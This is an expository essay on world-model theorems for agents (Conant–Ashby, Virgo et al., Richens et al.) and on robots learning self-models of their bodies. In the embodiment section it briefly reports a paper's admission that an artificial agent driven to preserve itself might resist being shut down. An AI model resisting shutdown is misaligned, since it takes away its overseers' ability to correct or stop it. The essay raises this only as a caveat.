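Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, so that they vary as little as possible. Suppose half the nights are cold and half are mild. A controller that uses high heat on cold nights and low heat on mild ones brings the room to 20 degrees every morning, so the entropy is zero. If it chose between high and low heat by coin toss on cold nights, the room would be at 15 degrees on a quarter of mornings, and the entropy would be 0.81 bits.

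The proof generalizes this example. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it shifted some probability from the rarer outcome to the commoner one, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and their entropy would fall. So an optimal regulator never mixes its responses in this way. It might still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome, such as two identical switches for high heat, but it would do equally well with only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response to each event, so its responses are a function of what happens in the system:

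$$h: \text{events in the system} \to \text{responses of the regulator}$$

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because of this function. They concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, such as one that picks between the two switches at random, but they call these unnecessarily complex.

However, *h* can give the same response to every event. If a cellar stays at 20 degrees on low heat whatever the weather, the simplest optimal controller always uses low heat. This controller counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *General agents contain world models*, saying that having one fixed response to each event is not meaningful evidence of a model.

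Even when the responses differ, the function describes only what the regulator does. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) points out that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is *equivalent* to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses a response. It doesn't follow that the regulator works out the state internally. The post's modified theorem gives conditions under which an optimal, minimal regulator must build a model.

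So the 1970 theorem is valid, but it proves much less than its title suggests. People still cite the title. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, criticizes writers who use the theorem to argue that machines are conscious, but accepts that regulation requires internal models and says that a thermostat contains one.

Control theory has a related but more rigorous result, the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the principle is that, under suitable conditions, a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, a controller needs something inside it that oscillates at the same frequency. Such a copy is much closer to what most people mean by a model, but the principle depends on strong assumptions. The paper proposes another version, in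 which the world and the regulator are both computer programs. If the regulator keeps the results simple, the two programs must share information.

### A thermostat with beliefs

Virgo and colleagues kept the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changed what "model" means. In their theorem, an agent has a model if an observer can treat each of its internal states as a belief about the environment, and if these beliefs change as they should when the agent acts and gets new sensor readings.

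A smaller version of the earlier thermostat shows how this works. *X* again contains "on" and "off", but *Y* contains only the temperatures 1, 2, 3 and 4. The room still warms or cools by one each step, within its range, and the sensor now reads the exact new temperature. The heater turns on if the reading is 2 or below and off if it is 3 or above.

The environment's function *e* maps *Y* × *A* to *Y* × *S*. For example, *e*(2, on) = (3, 3), because a room at 2 with the heater on warms to 3, and the sensor reads 3. If an observer wants the temperature to stay at 2 or 3, the good set *G* contains four of the eight coupled states.

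| State now | In *G*? | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (on, 1) | no | (on, 2) |
| (on, 2) | yes | (off, 3) |
| (on, 3) | yes | (off, 4) |
| (on, 4) | no | (off, 4) |
| (off, 1) | no | (on, 1) |
| (off, 2) | yes | (on, 1) |
| (off, 3) | yes | (on, 2) |
| (off, 4) | no | (off, 3) |

From (on, 3) the room gets too warm, and from (off, 2) it gets too cold. The other two good states lead to each other, so the system never leaves the set

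$$R = \{(\text{on}, 2),\ (\text{off}, 3)\}$$

Virgo and colleagues define a regulating set *R* as a non-empty part of *G* that the system cannot leave. An agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists.

The regulating set also supplies the beliefs. When the agent is in state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that *R* pairs with *x*:

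$$\psi(x) = \{\,y \in Y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

Here ψ(on) = {2} and ψ(off) = {3}, so ψ assigns a thermostat that is on the "belief" that the room is at 2, and one that is off the "belief" that it is at 3.

Not every assignment of beliefs is acceptable. Someone who knew that the room was at 2 and turned on the heater would expect it to reach 3, and the new belief has to agree with this. Writing *r*(*x*) for the agent's action and *u*(*x*, *s*) for its next state after the reading *s*, the beliefs are consistent if, for every *x* and *s*,

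$$\{\,y' : (y',s) = e(y, r(x)) \text{ for some } y \in \psi(x)\,\} \subseteq \psi(u(x,s))$$

The left-hand side lists every state that the environment could now be in, given the old belief, the action and the reading. The new belief must include all of them. For the thermostat in state "on", the only possibility is a temperature of 3 and a reading of 3. The heater then turns off, and "off" means believing that the temperature is 3, so the condition holds. If somebody opens a window and the sensor reads 1, no temperature fits both the old belief and the reading, so the left-hand side is empty and the condition allows any new belief.

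Virgo and colleagues prove that *R* is closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently. The proof mostly restates closure in terms of beliefs. By the definition of ψ, the pair (*x*, *y*) is in *R* if and only if the agent considers *y* possible when it is in state *x*. *R* is closed if every pair in it leads to a pair in it. So whenever the environment's true state is among those the agent considers possible, its next state is among those the agent will then consider possible. Stating this separately for each sensor reading gives the condition above. Each step is reversible, so consistent beliefs also imply that *R* is closed.

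Under the main theorem, an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs according to which its goal is always met. In the thermostat's case, *R* lies inside *G*, so the observer can interpret it as always believing that the temperature is 2 or 3, which is what the observer wants.

Using a good set also avoids a problem with judging regulators by entropy, where lower is better. If the heater jammed on, the room would soon reach 4 and stay there, so its temperature would have zero entropy. The working thermostat alternates between 2 and 3, which gives one bit of entropy, so it would score worse than the broken one. Conant and Ashby also discuss good sets, but their proof relies on entropy.

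They also thought any regulator that waits for an error before responding, as a thermostat does, is inferior to one that detects the cause. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body produces heat in advance. This is a good argument that information about causes improves regulation, though a simple reflex could provide the improvement.

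### What the observer adds

The same thermostat can have different beliefs if the observer chooses a different regulating set. Suppose any temperature from 1 to 4 is acceptable. The observer could still use the two-state set above, but could also choose

$$\{(\text{on}, 1),\ (\text{on}, 2),\ (\text{off}, 3),\ (\text{off}, 4)\}$$

which the system never leaves either. "On" now means believing that the room is at 1 or 2, and "off" means believing that it is at 3 or 4. If the room warms from 1 to 2, the sensor reads exactly 2, but the thermostat stays in the state that means "1 or 2". Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, which is why a new belief has to include the remaining possibilities but can include others as well.

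In their view, a model therefore depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and which regulating set explains its success. But how the thermostat and the room behave is a physical fact, and it limits which beliefs the observer can attribute to the thermostat. With this room as the model, "on" can't mean "the room is at 4", because a thermostat that is on at 4 is soon on at 2 as well.

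The environment in the agent's model doesn't have to be the real one. If an engineer moves the thermostat to a laboratory and connects it to a heater in a larger room, an observer can still interpret the thermostat as believing it is in the old room. The theorem shows only that an agent that *would* regulate a certain environment can be interpreted as having a model of that environment.

A doorstop is the extreme case, with one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. Its only belief is therefore that the world is somewhere in *R*. This belief never changes, because a world in *R* will still be in *R* at the next step. Nothing about the doorstop varies with its environment, although that environment may be very complicated, with people and draughts pushing the door, and *R* may be a complicated set. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop has a model under their definition,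 and call it trivial.

Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who interviews witnesses and looks for clues until only one suspect is left. The detective's beliefs change with the evidence and affect whom the detective questions next. Attributing beliefs to the detective therefore explains something that attributing them to the doorstop doesn't. Many agents fall between these extremes, and Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

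Conant and Ashby took their theorem to mean that an engineer should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice because the model in their own theorem may be trivial. An engineer who needs a doorstop, for example, can make a wedge without building a model first. They proved their theorem for every good regulator in a world with fixed rules and discrete steps, and it is this general because it requires so little of a model. They say that extending it to worlds with chance is not straightforward.

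### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, someone could reconstruct how its environment works from the agent's choices alone.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent always sees its current state, and that the probabilities don't change over time. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other.

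The agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and always chooses the same action for the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the shelf, then pick up a box, then return", or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ)*p*, where *p* is the best possible agent's probability of success and δ is the agent's failure rate.

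A world model here is an estimate of the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines such an estimate for every transition, and that its error is at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P* is the true probability. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.8. If the robot's failure rate is 0.2 and it can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.063 of the truth. If it can handle goals of depth 10,001, the estimate is within about 0.0063. The error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, even if the agent fails often, as long as δ is below 1.

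The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, someone tells the robot: "Either press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most seven times, or press the right button, then push it ten times and have it open more than seven times." The door has a 68% chance of opening more than seven times, so a perfect robot presses the right button. If the goal uses eight instead of seven, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most eight times, so the robot presses the left button. Anyone watching which button it presses can conclude that the door opens about eight times in ten, without looking inside the robot or pushing the door.

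The bound is weakest for rare events. Suppose an anvil has a one in 10,000 chance of falling when the robot enters a certain corridor. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound permits an error of about 0.0016, which is 16 times the probability. The robot could therefore meet the theorem's standard even if no one could tell from its policy whether anvils ever fall there.

Agents with only immediate goals are also exempt. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve at once, studying its policy can't yield any useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Their theorem also doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one goal. It doesn't conflict with the doorstop example, because it covers agents that pursue many long-range goals, while the other theorem covers anything that stays within limits.

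To test the method, the researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce better agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

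### How much the theorem establishes

An agent may contain a world model in this sense without ever using it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. In an earlier version of the paper, *General agents need world models*, they wrote that general agents "are" world models, but they changed this to "contain" in the later version.

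One could also object that the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. A robot that reliably presses the correct button for every version of the door goal is in effect answering questions about the door's probability, so it is not surprising that its choices reveal that probability. The theorem is still informative, because the agent need not have been trained to predict anything, and because the same goals work for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions.

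*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes fewer assumptions. It allows the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to pick a button would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

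Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough to work out the probabilities used by agents that don't choose at random. Each goal compares only two sequences, such as the door opening seven times in a row and the door sticking once. If the door opens with probability 0.8, the probability is 21% for seven openings in a row, 20% for sticking once, and 17% for eight openings in a row. A perfect agent therefore chooses seven openings over sticking once, but sticking once over eight openings. From these two choices, an observer can work out that the door opens with a probability between 0.79 and 0.82.

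Cifuentes's most surprising result is that the theorem still holds if the agent can't see the state of the environment. Even if every state looks the same, a sufficiently good agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities. This is possible because the goals refer to the environment's real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The agent also isn't penalized for taking a long time, so after pressing the first button it can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes leaves open how much of a model such goals would require in less extreme cases.

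No embedded agent sees the whole state of its world. If an agent judges its success only by its own inputs, it may have less reason to model what causes them.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that it is unrealistic to expect an agent to be nearly optimal everywhere. A single weak point can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if it doesn't affect most of what the agent does. An online shopping agent might handle every page well except one unusual checkout form. If it always fails at some goal that requires the form, δ is 1 and the error bound divides by zero. This objection limits where the theorem applies but doesn't refute it. The paper therefore looks for guarantees about specific tasks, for agents whose knowledge of the world has gaps.

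Adapting to a changed environment requires even more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent with a new goal may only need to know that they do. But if somebody removes the lamp, the agent needs to know whether the lamp made the fan start. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

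### Bodies that do the work of control

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991. As Richens and colleagues summarize it, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that perceive and act without learning explicit representations. For example, a warehouse robot can check whether a shelf is empty by looking at it, instead of keeping a record that might be out of date.

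The robot can see the present state of the shelf, but not what would happen if it put a heavy box there. Even the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which see the entire state of their environment at every step, need information about the consequences of actions they haven't taken. If "model" includes information that is only implicit in an agent's choices, the theorem contradicts the strongest form of Brooks's proposal, that agents can do everything without a model. It doesn't contradict his advice about design, since an engineer can build a robot without an explicit model and let an implicit one develop. Engineers build systems both with and without explicit models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers policies learned directly from demonstrations, separate world models for planning, and systems that learn a policy and a world model together.

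A body can also make some modelling unnecessary. Around 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without a motor, a sensor or a computer. Gravity provides the energy, and the legs swing forward like pendulums. A robot with stiff, motorized legs might have to predict where each foot will land and correct its balance. The passive walker doesn't have to do either, because the length and weight of its legs keep it steady. Similarly, a laptop with a large enough heat sink doesn't need to monitor its processor's temperature, while a thinner one has to measure the temperature and slow down before it overheats.

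These walkers show that at least one useful behaviour needs no internal model in the ordinary sense, but not that a machine could do much else this way. A passive walker has no way to select a different action, such as turning around or climbing back up the slope.

How Virgo and colleagues' theorem describes the walker depends on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. If the legs belong to the environment, the agent is only a controller that does nothing. Like the doorstop, it has one state, and its model is trivial. If the legs belong to the agent, their angles and speeds are its states and the slope is its environment. The model is then less trivial, because each state counts as a belief that the slope is one of those on which a machine in that state would keep walking.

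### Do vulnerable agents need to model themselves?

A body can also give an agent more to model, because the body can fail. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* starts from the fact that events in the environment can change an embedded agent's sensors, policy and actuators. Some of these changes lead to terminal states, such as death, from which the agent can't recover. The agent drifts towards these states unless it acts to avoid them.

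To avoid failures for long, an embodied agent has to predict whether it will still be able to sense and act. Its world model therefore has to track whether its sensors and motors work, how reliable its current policy is, and how far it can trust its own predictions. For example, a robot with a worn wheel bearing might plan a shorter route, and one with a dirty camera might stop to clean it before going near the stairs.

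The paper suggests that such an agent should seek empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence its future. In a world without chance, an agent that can reach eight states within a given number of steps has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If damage leaves it with only two reachable states, it has 1 bit. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid death and injury without a separate rule for each.

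This proposal has not been proved, and the paper outlines a framework for testing it. It cites simulations as support, including some in which agents that try to keep as many future paths open as possible explore freely when they have plenty of energy and go straight to food when their energy is low. But this behaviour doesn't require much of a self-model. A reflex that responds to low energy could produce it, just as a thermostat responds to a low temperature. The paper also acknowledges that an artificial agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down.

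Neither of the 2025 theorems fills this gap. Virgo and colleagues' theorem still applies when the good set restricts only the agent's own state, so it covers a robot that has to keep its battery charged. Suppose that at 25% charge the robot will keep going only if a charger is within ten metres. In that state, the robot "believes" that a charger is within ten metres, which is a belief about the environment even though the goal is about the robot.

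Richens and colleagues' theorem can cover some facts about the body if the theorist includes them in the environment's state. One could then work out from the robot's policy how quickly its battery drains and recharges. But they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out terminal states such as the robot being permanently destroyed by an anvil. They suggest that the risk of death could explain why animals need world models, since an animal that might not survive a failed attempt has to succeed at new tasks the first time. That is plausible, but their proof doesn't cover a world in which the animal can die.

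In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that a system is embodied only if it takes part in building, changing and maintaining its own body. By that standard, a program that can't move could be more embodied than a walking robot. They don't think vulnerability is enough. Soufflés and whirlpools fall apart too, but nothing in them acts to prevent it. A phone can send increasingly urgent warnings as its battery runs down, but only if an engineer programs it to, and if the battery dies, the phone works just as well once somebody charges it.

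This is also a proposal about what "embodied" should mean, but it separates vulnerability from having a self-model, which the argument from vulnerability joins. A laptop that forecasts its battery life has a self-model, although a flat battery does it little harm. A soufflé can collapse permanently but has no self-model. Vulnerability produces a self-model only if something connects the two, such as evolution, learning or an engineer. Beaulieu and Kriegman point to work by the cybernetician Gordon Pask on systems whose parts can grow. If a part receives energy for growth only when its response to heat or light is useful, it can become sensitive to heat or light without anyone designing it as a sensor. An ordinary image classifier never starts to sense temperature, even if that would help it classify images.

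## What have robots learned about their own bodies?

A robot can learn a self-model from its own movements. Suppose the warehouse robot has an arm made of one straight link but isn't programmed with the link's length, *L*. When the link points at an angle θ above the horizontal, its tip is *L* sin θ above the shoulder. The robot raises the arm to 30 degrees and its camera shows the tip 25 cm above the shoulder, so *L* must be 50 cm. The robot can now work out, without moving, that it needs an angle of about 53 degrees to reach a shelf 40 cm above the shoulder. If the tip gets only 32 cm up at that angle, the prediction was wrong, and the robot can refit the model to get a length of 40 cm. Perhaps the last 10 cm of the link broke off.

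No measurement is exact, so in practice the robot would take several and choose the length that fits them best:

$$\hat L = \arg\min_L \sum_i (h_i - L\sin\theta_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the height of the tip at angle $\theta_i$. In most experiments on learned self-models, the robot moves, records its sensor readings, fits a model to them, plans with the model, and refits it when predictions fail. Real arms have several joints, and the robot usually isn't given the formula, so it has to learn that too.

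Refitting can also go wrong. A prediction might fail only because somebody bumped the camera, and a robot whose program treats the camera as fixed would then refit its model as if its arm had changed shape.

### A robot that lost part of a leg

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot that worked out its own layout. It had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors. Its program searched the possible flat arrangements of eight limbs, including long chains, for the one that explained how the main body tilted when the motors turned.

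After the robot's first movement, the program searched for 15 candidate self-models that fitted the tilt readings. It then looked for the movement for which their predictions differed most, because that movement would rule out the most mistakes. The robot made the movement, and the program improved the candidates. After 16 rounds, the program used the best candidate to plan a way of walking.

The researchers ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions in which the robot moved at random. All three versions used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations. The full procedure found the correct layout in 13 of the 30 runs, and the random versions found it in seven and eight. For the walking tests, the researchers took the model from the run whose candidates agreed most closely, which the robot could measure for itself.

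They then removed the lower part of one leg. The program kept the layout it had learned and adjusted only the sizes of the limbs. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the program's estimate was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 cm and 4.6 cm for the random versions. Despite an error of more than a fifth, its models were accurate enough to produce a new gait that moved the robot forward.

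### Learning a shape from cameras

Later robots learned their shape from cameras, with a neural network in place of a list of possible limbs. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, placed five depth cameras around an arm with four moving joints. A depth camera measures how far away each point in its image is. The network takes a point in space and the four joint angles, and estimates how far the point would be from the arm's surface:

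$$F(x, y, z, \theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3, \theta_4)$$

The result is zero if the point would lie on the surface. To touch a ball, a program looks for joint angles that make *F* zero at a point on the ball. To avoid a box, it rejects angles that bring *F* too close to zero anywhere on the box.

The real arm moved into 7,888 random poses, which took about eight seconds each and roughly 17.5 hours in total. The model's error was about 1% of the size of the workspace. The model beat two simple baselines, one that picked a recorded pose at random and one that picked the recorded pose with the most similar joint angles. In simulation, the researchers set 100 tasks that required reaching past a block. The planner found a route for 95 of them, and 92 of those routes avoided collisions.

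To test recovery, the researchers unplugged one of the motors. The prediction error jumped, and the program searched for joint angles that would produce the shape the cameras recorded. One joint came out near 90 degrees whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program attributed the error to a change in the arm's shape. The model adapted after 50 new examples and about eight minutes of training. The program checked for only these two kinds of change, and only one at a time.

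*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) models a robot arm using one ordinary camera instead of five calibrated ones. For each point in space and set of joint angles, a network estimates whether the arm would fill the point and whether the camera could see it there. A program adds up these estimates along each line of sight to draw a silhouette, and training reduces the difference between that silhouette and the real one.

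The researchers collected 12,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels and kept 2,000 for testing. Each of the arm's four joints had 21 positions, from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 9, so the arm had 21⁴ = 194,481 possible poses. The 10,000 images left for training and validation covered only about one pose in 19, so the network had to predict the arm's shape in the others.

It had a lower error than the same two baselines on two arms, though the paper shows these errors only in bar charts. One arm used its self-model to trace a spiral in the air and to move around obstacles whose positions the researchers supplied. The researchers then replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the images, but retraining on 10 to 10,000 new images reduced the mismatch.

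Hu and colleagues built the axes of the arm's first two joints into their model, so they overstate slightly when they present their method as needing no prior knowledge of how the joints move the arm. An arm that turns in front of a fixed camera looks the same as a fixed arm with a camera circling it, so the program uses the first two joint angles to calculate where that circling camera would be.

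The researchers also compare the robot to a person looking in a mirror, but their robot didn't have to recognise itself. They painted the arms black and blue and put them in front of a plain background so a colour filter could pick them out, in effect supplying the bridge hypothesis themselves.

A colour filter wouldn't be enough for a robot to pick out its own body in a warehouse with other robots in view. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) instead matches what a robot's joint sensors measure with what its camera shows. If the elbow sensor measures a bend of 30 degrees and only one of the two arms in view bends that much, that arm is probably the robot's own. This method couldn't tell apart two identical robots that always moved together.

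### Learning how a body responds to commands

It is hard to describe a soft robot by its joint angles, because it may not have any joints. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, taught a network how each part of a robot moves when the commands change. *Nature* published the work in 2025. If *x* is a point on the robot, *I* is the current camera image and δ*u* is a small change in the commands, the model predicts that the point will move by

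$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

*J* is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, and each point has its own. Suppose one extra unit of command to motor 1 lifts a fingertip by 3 mm, and one extra unit to motor 2 lifts it by 1 mm. Raising the first command by two units and lowering the second by one would lift the fingertip by 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 mm. A controller solves the reverse problem, searching for the commands that produce the movement it needs.

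For training, each robot carried out random commands for two or three hours while 12 cameras recorded it. The network took the image from one camera and predicted the movement another camera would record. Once trained, it needed only one camera.

Li and colleagues tried this on four machines: a soft hand driven by air pressure, a flexible platform that moves like a wrist, a six-motor educational arm costing about $270, and a commercial hand costing more than $15,000. The expensive hand reached its target poses with errors of less than 3 degrees per joint and less than 4 mm at each fingertip. The cheap arm, whose loose gears make it hard to model, drew shapes in the air with an average error of less than 6 mm. These are good results for a controller that relies only on a camera, but the 2024 version of the paper doesn't compare them with the results of another controller on the same tasks.

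The researchers also glued a rod to the flexible platform and hung 350 grams of weights from it, so that the platform tilted even at rest. Without retraining, the platform still came within about 7.3 mm of its target. The controller receives a new image about 12 times a second and corrects the platform's course, so it can work even when the self-model is somewhat wrong. This is partly what Brooks meant when he said that the world is its own best model.

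The method works only if the effect of a command can be predicted from an image. Li and colleagues give the example of a walking robot filmed from outside. If the image doesn't show whether a foot is touching the ground, the model can't predict what pushing with that leg will do. They also let the robot settle after every training command, so their model describes where its parts end up, not how they swing on the way.

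*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) puts the camera on the robot, facing outwards, so the robot's body need not appear in the video. The model takes recent images and motor commands and uses the apparent motion of the ground to predict the robot's next states. To do this well, it has to capture, at least implicitly, the effects of the robot's weight distribution, its friction with the ground, and the delays in its sensors.

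### Does a model of one body work for another?

Each of these self-models describes one body, and the researchers trained a new model for each robot. Other groups have trained a single world model on videos of many robots. The model receives an image and a planned series of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. If it has learned physics and not just what particular robots look like, it should also work for a robot that wasn't in its training videos.

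*XEWorld* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five two-armed robots in a simulator. The robots performed the same 25 tasks in scenes that were identical down to the lighting, so only the body differed. The researchers trained a model on three of the robots and tested it on the other two, Franka and Piper. Franka and Piper are about equally similar to the training robots in how they move, but Piper looks much more like them than Franka does.

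One measure in the study compares the robot's predicted outline with its real one. It divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

| What the model receives | Franka | Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Motion of each pixel | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Pixel motion and one picture of the robot | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Pixel motion and nine pictures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
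| Pixel motion and a short video of the joints moving | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Pixel motion and a correctly posed picture at every step | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The model did badly when it received only joint angles, because the same angles put different robots in different places. Showing it what the new robot looked like barely improved the outline. The outline improved a lot only when the researchers supplied a picture of the robot in the correct pose for every step.

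But producing that picture and calculating the pixel motion from the planned actions both require an accurate geometric model of the new robot. The engineers had therefore already worked out where the body would go. The world model only had to draw the robot in the scene and predict what would happen to the objects around it.

*XEWorld* concludes that these models mostly match visual patterns, because their errors correlated much more closely with how different a new robot looked than with how differently it could move. This fits most of the table, but not the first row, where the familiar-looking Piper did worse than Franka. Five robots are also too few to separate the two explanations confidently.

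The researchers then trained the model on a few examples of the new robot. It learned to draw that robot but became worse at drawing the robots it had trained on earlier. An arm adapting to damage might not need its old self-model, at least until a technician repairs the arm.

Another approach describes actions in a way that doesn't depend on the body. Two arms may need different motor commands to move a cup ten centimetres to the left, but the cup moves the same way. A *latent action* is a code for such a change, which a network learns from video. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) compares a world model that uses one shared set of codes with one that encodes each robot's actions separately. The shared version improved when trained on more kinds of robot, while the separate version got worse and improved only when the extra data came from the same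 robot.

*DexLatentWorld* (2026) applies the idea to robot hands, including three that were not in the training data. The model extracted codes from one hand's movement and used them to predict another's. Its errors were about as large as when both hands were the same, and well below the 49.5 mm error of a baseline that predicted no movement. The codes had lost most, but not all, of the information about the body. A classifier given the codes identified which of 11 robots had produced them 26.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it used the network's ordinary visual features and 9.1% for guessing.

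So these world models transfer better when they leave out the details of a particular body, which must then be supplied separately. *DexLatentWorld* starts each prediction from a three-dimensional scan of the new hand. *SkelWAM* (2026) represents every robot as a simplified skeleton, predicts how the skeleton should move, and then uses a separate decoder for each robot to turn the predicted motion into commands.

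What a robot learns about a task seems to transfer more easily than what it learns about its body. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes a model trained on a robot called AgiBot. On nine tasks it hadn't practised, the robot made 38.3% progress on average. This rose to 55.4% when the researchers added videos of a different two-armed robot doing the tasks, without a record of that robot's commands. Videos of people raised it to 54.3%. The standard errors were about ten percentage points, too large to tell which videos helped more. In both cases, the model was still controlling AgiBot, which it had already learned to do.

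The format of a model's inputs doesn't always show which body it has. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) tests control programs on two real arms, Piper and Piper-X, whose parts move differently but whose cameras and joint sensors produce data of the same size. A program that receives no label for the arm would have to infer the difference from its camera images or from the results of its movements.

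The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) finds that transfer to a new robot without new training remains extremely difficult when that robot differs a lot from those in the training data. For example, a robot with a suction cup can't pick up a mug by copying the movements of a five-fingered hand, so it needs a different strategy.

### Asking a language model what body it has

A language model contains a great deal of information about robots before anyone connects it to one. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model could work out what kind of body it was in. They sent Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts text and images, data from a wheeled robot called the Mecabot Pro. The data came from a camera, a laser range finder, a motion sensor and the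 robot's record of its position and speed.

A separate navigation program drove the robot around for three and a half minutes. Gemini produced 657 sets of guesses about what it was, how big it was, how it moved and where it was. It could see its earlier guesses each time. Another language model then scored each guess from 0 to 5.

Gemini first described itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. It soon settled on describing itself as a mobile indoor robot, which scored about 4. Its answers averaged 3.27 over the run, with averages of 3.37 for movement, 3.14 for size and 2.59 for its surroundings.

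The scoring was generous because the judge assessed whether Gemini's size estimate was plausible for a mobile robot. Gemini's average estimate was 24 cm long, 34 cm wide and 34 cm tall. The errors reported in the paper imply that the robot was about 54 cm long, 58 cm wide and 23 cm tall, so Gemini got both the size and the proportions wrong. The researchers also quote the answer "Slight positional adjustments to maintain balance" as evidence that Gemini understood its movement, although a robot like this one doesn't have to balance.

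The question also included part of the answer. According to the paper, Gemini had to identify what type of "navigating entity" it was, with robot, human and animal given as examples, and the examples of movement included rolling. Even without these hints, Gemini could have inferred "robot" from the presence of a laser range finder, so that answer is weak evidence that it recognised a body.

The tests with missing inputs are more informative. Without the camera, the average score for identity fell to 1.66, and Gemini often mistook itself for an inspection drone hovering in one place. Since the question was worded the same way, Gemini must have used the images to work out that it was on the ground. When the researchers removed Gemini's earlier guesses from its input, its scores jumped between 0 and 5. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take this to show that self-recognition depends on memory,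 but some of the stability may have come from Gemini reading its last answer and repeating it.

A stronger test would give Gemini recordings from the same sensors on a drone or in a person's backpack, and check whether its answers changed to match. It could also let Gemini choose the robot's movements. Bongard's robot picked the movements that would best distinguish between the candidate models of its body, but Gemini only received readings from a route that another program had chosen.

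### The missing computer

The self-models built for the four-legged robot, the camera-trained arms and the soft hand cover the position, shape and movement of limbs, but not the processor and memory that the models run on. Even if the computer were in a camera's view, these methods would capture only the outline of its case, not its computations.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the robot's self-model takes up 333 kilobytes, and calculating the arm's full shape in one pose takes 0.3 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The researchers measured both numbers, and the self-model can't predict either. The planner can use it to predict that the arm is about to hit a box, but not that the plan will arrive too late because the processor is busy.

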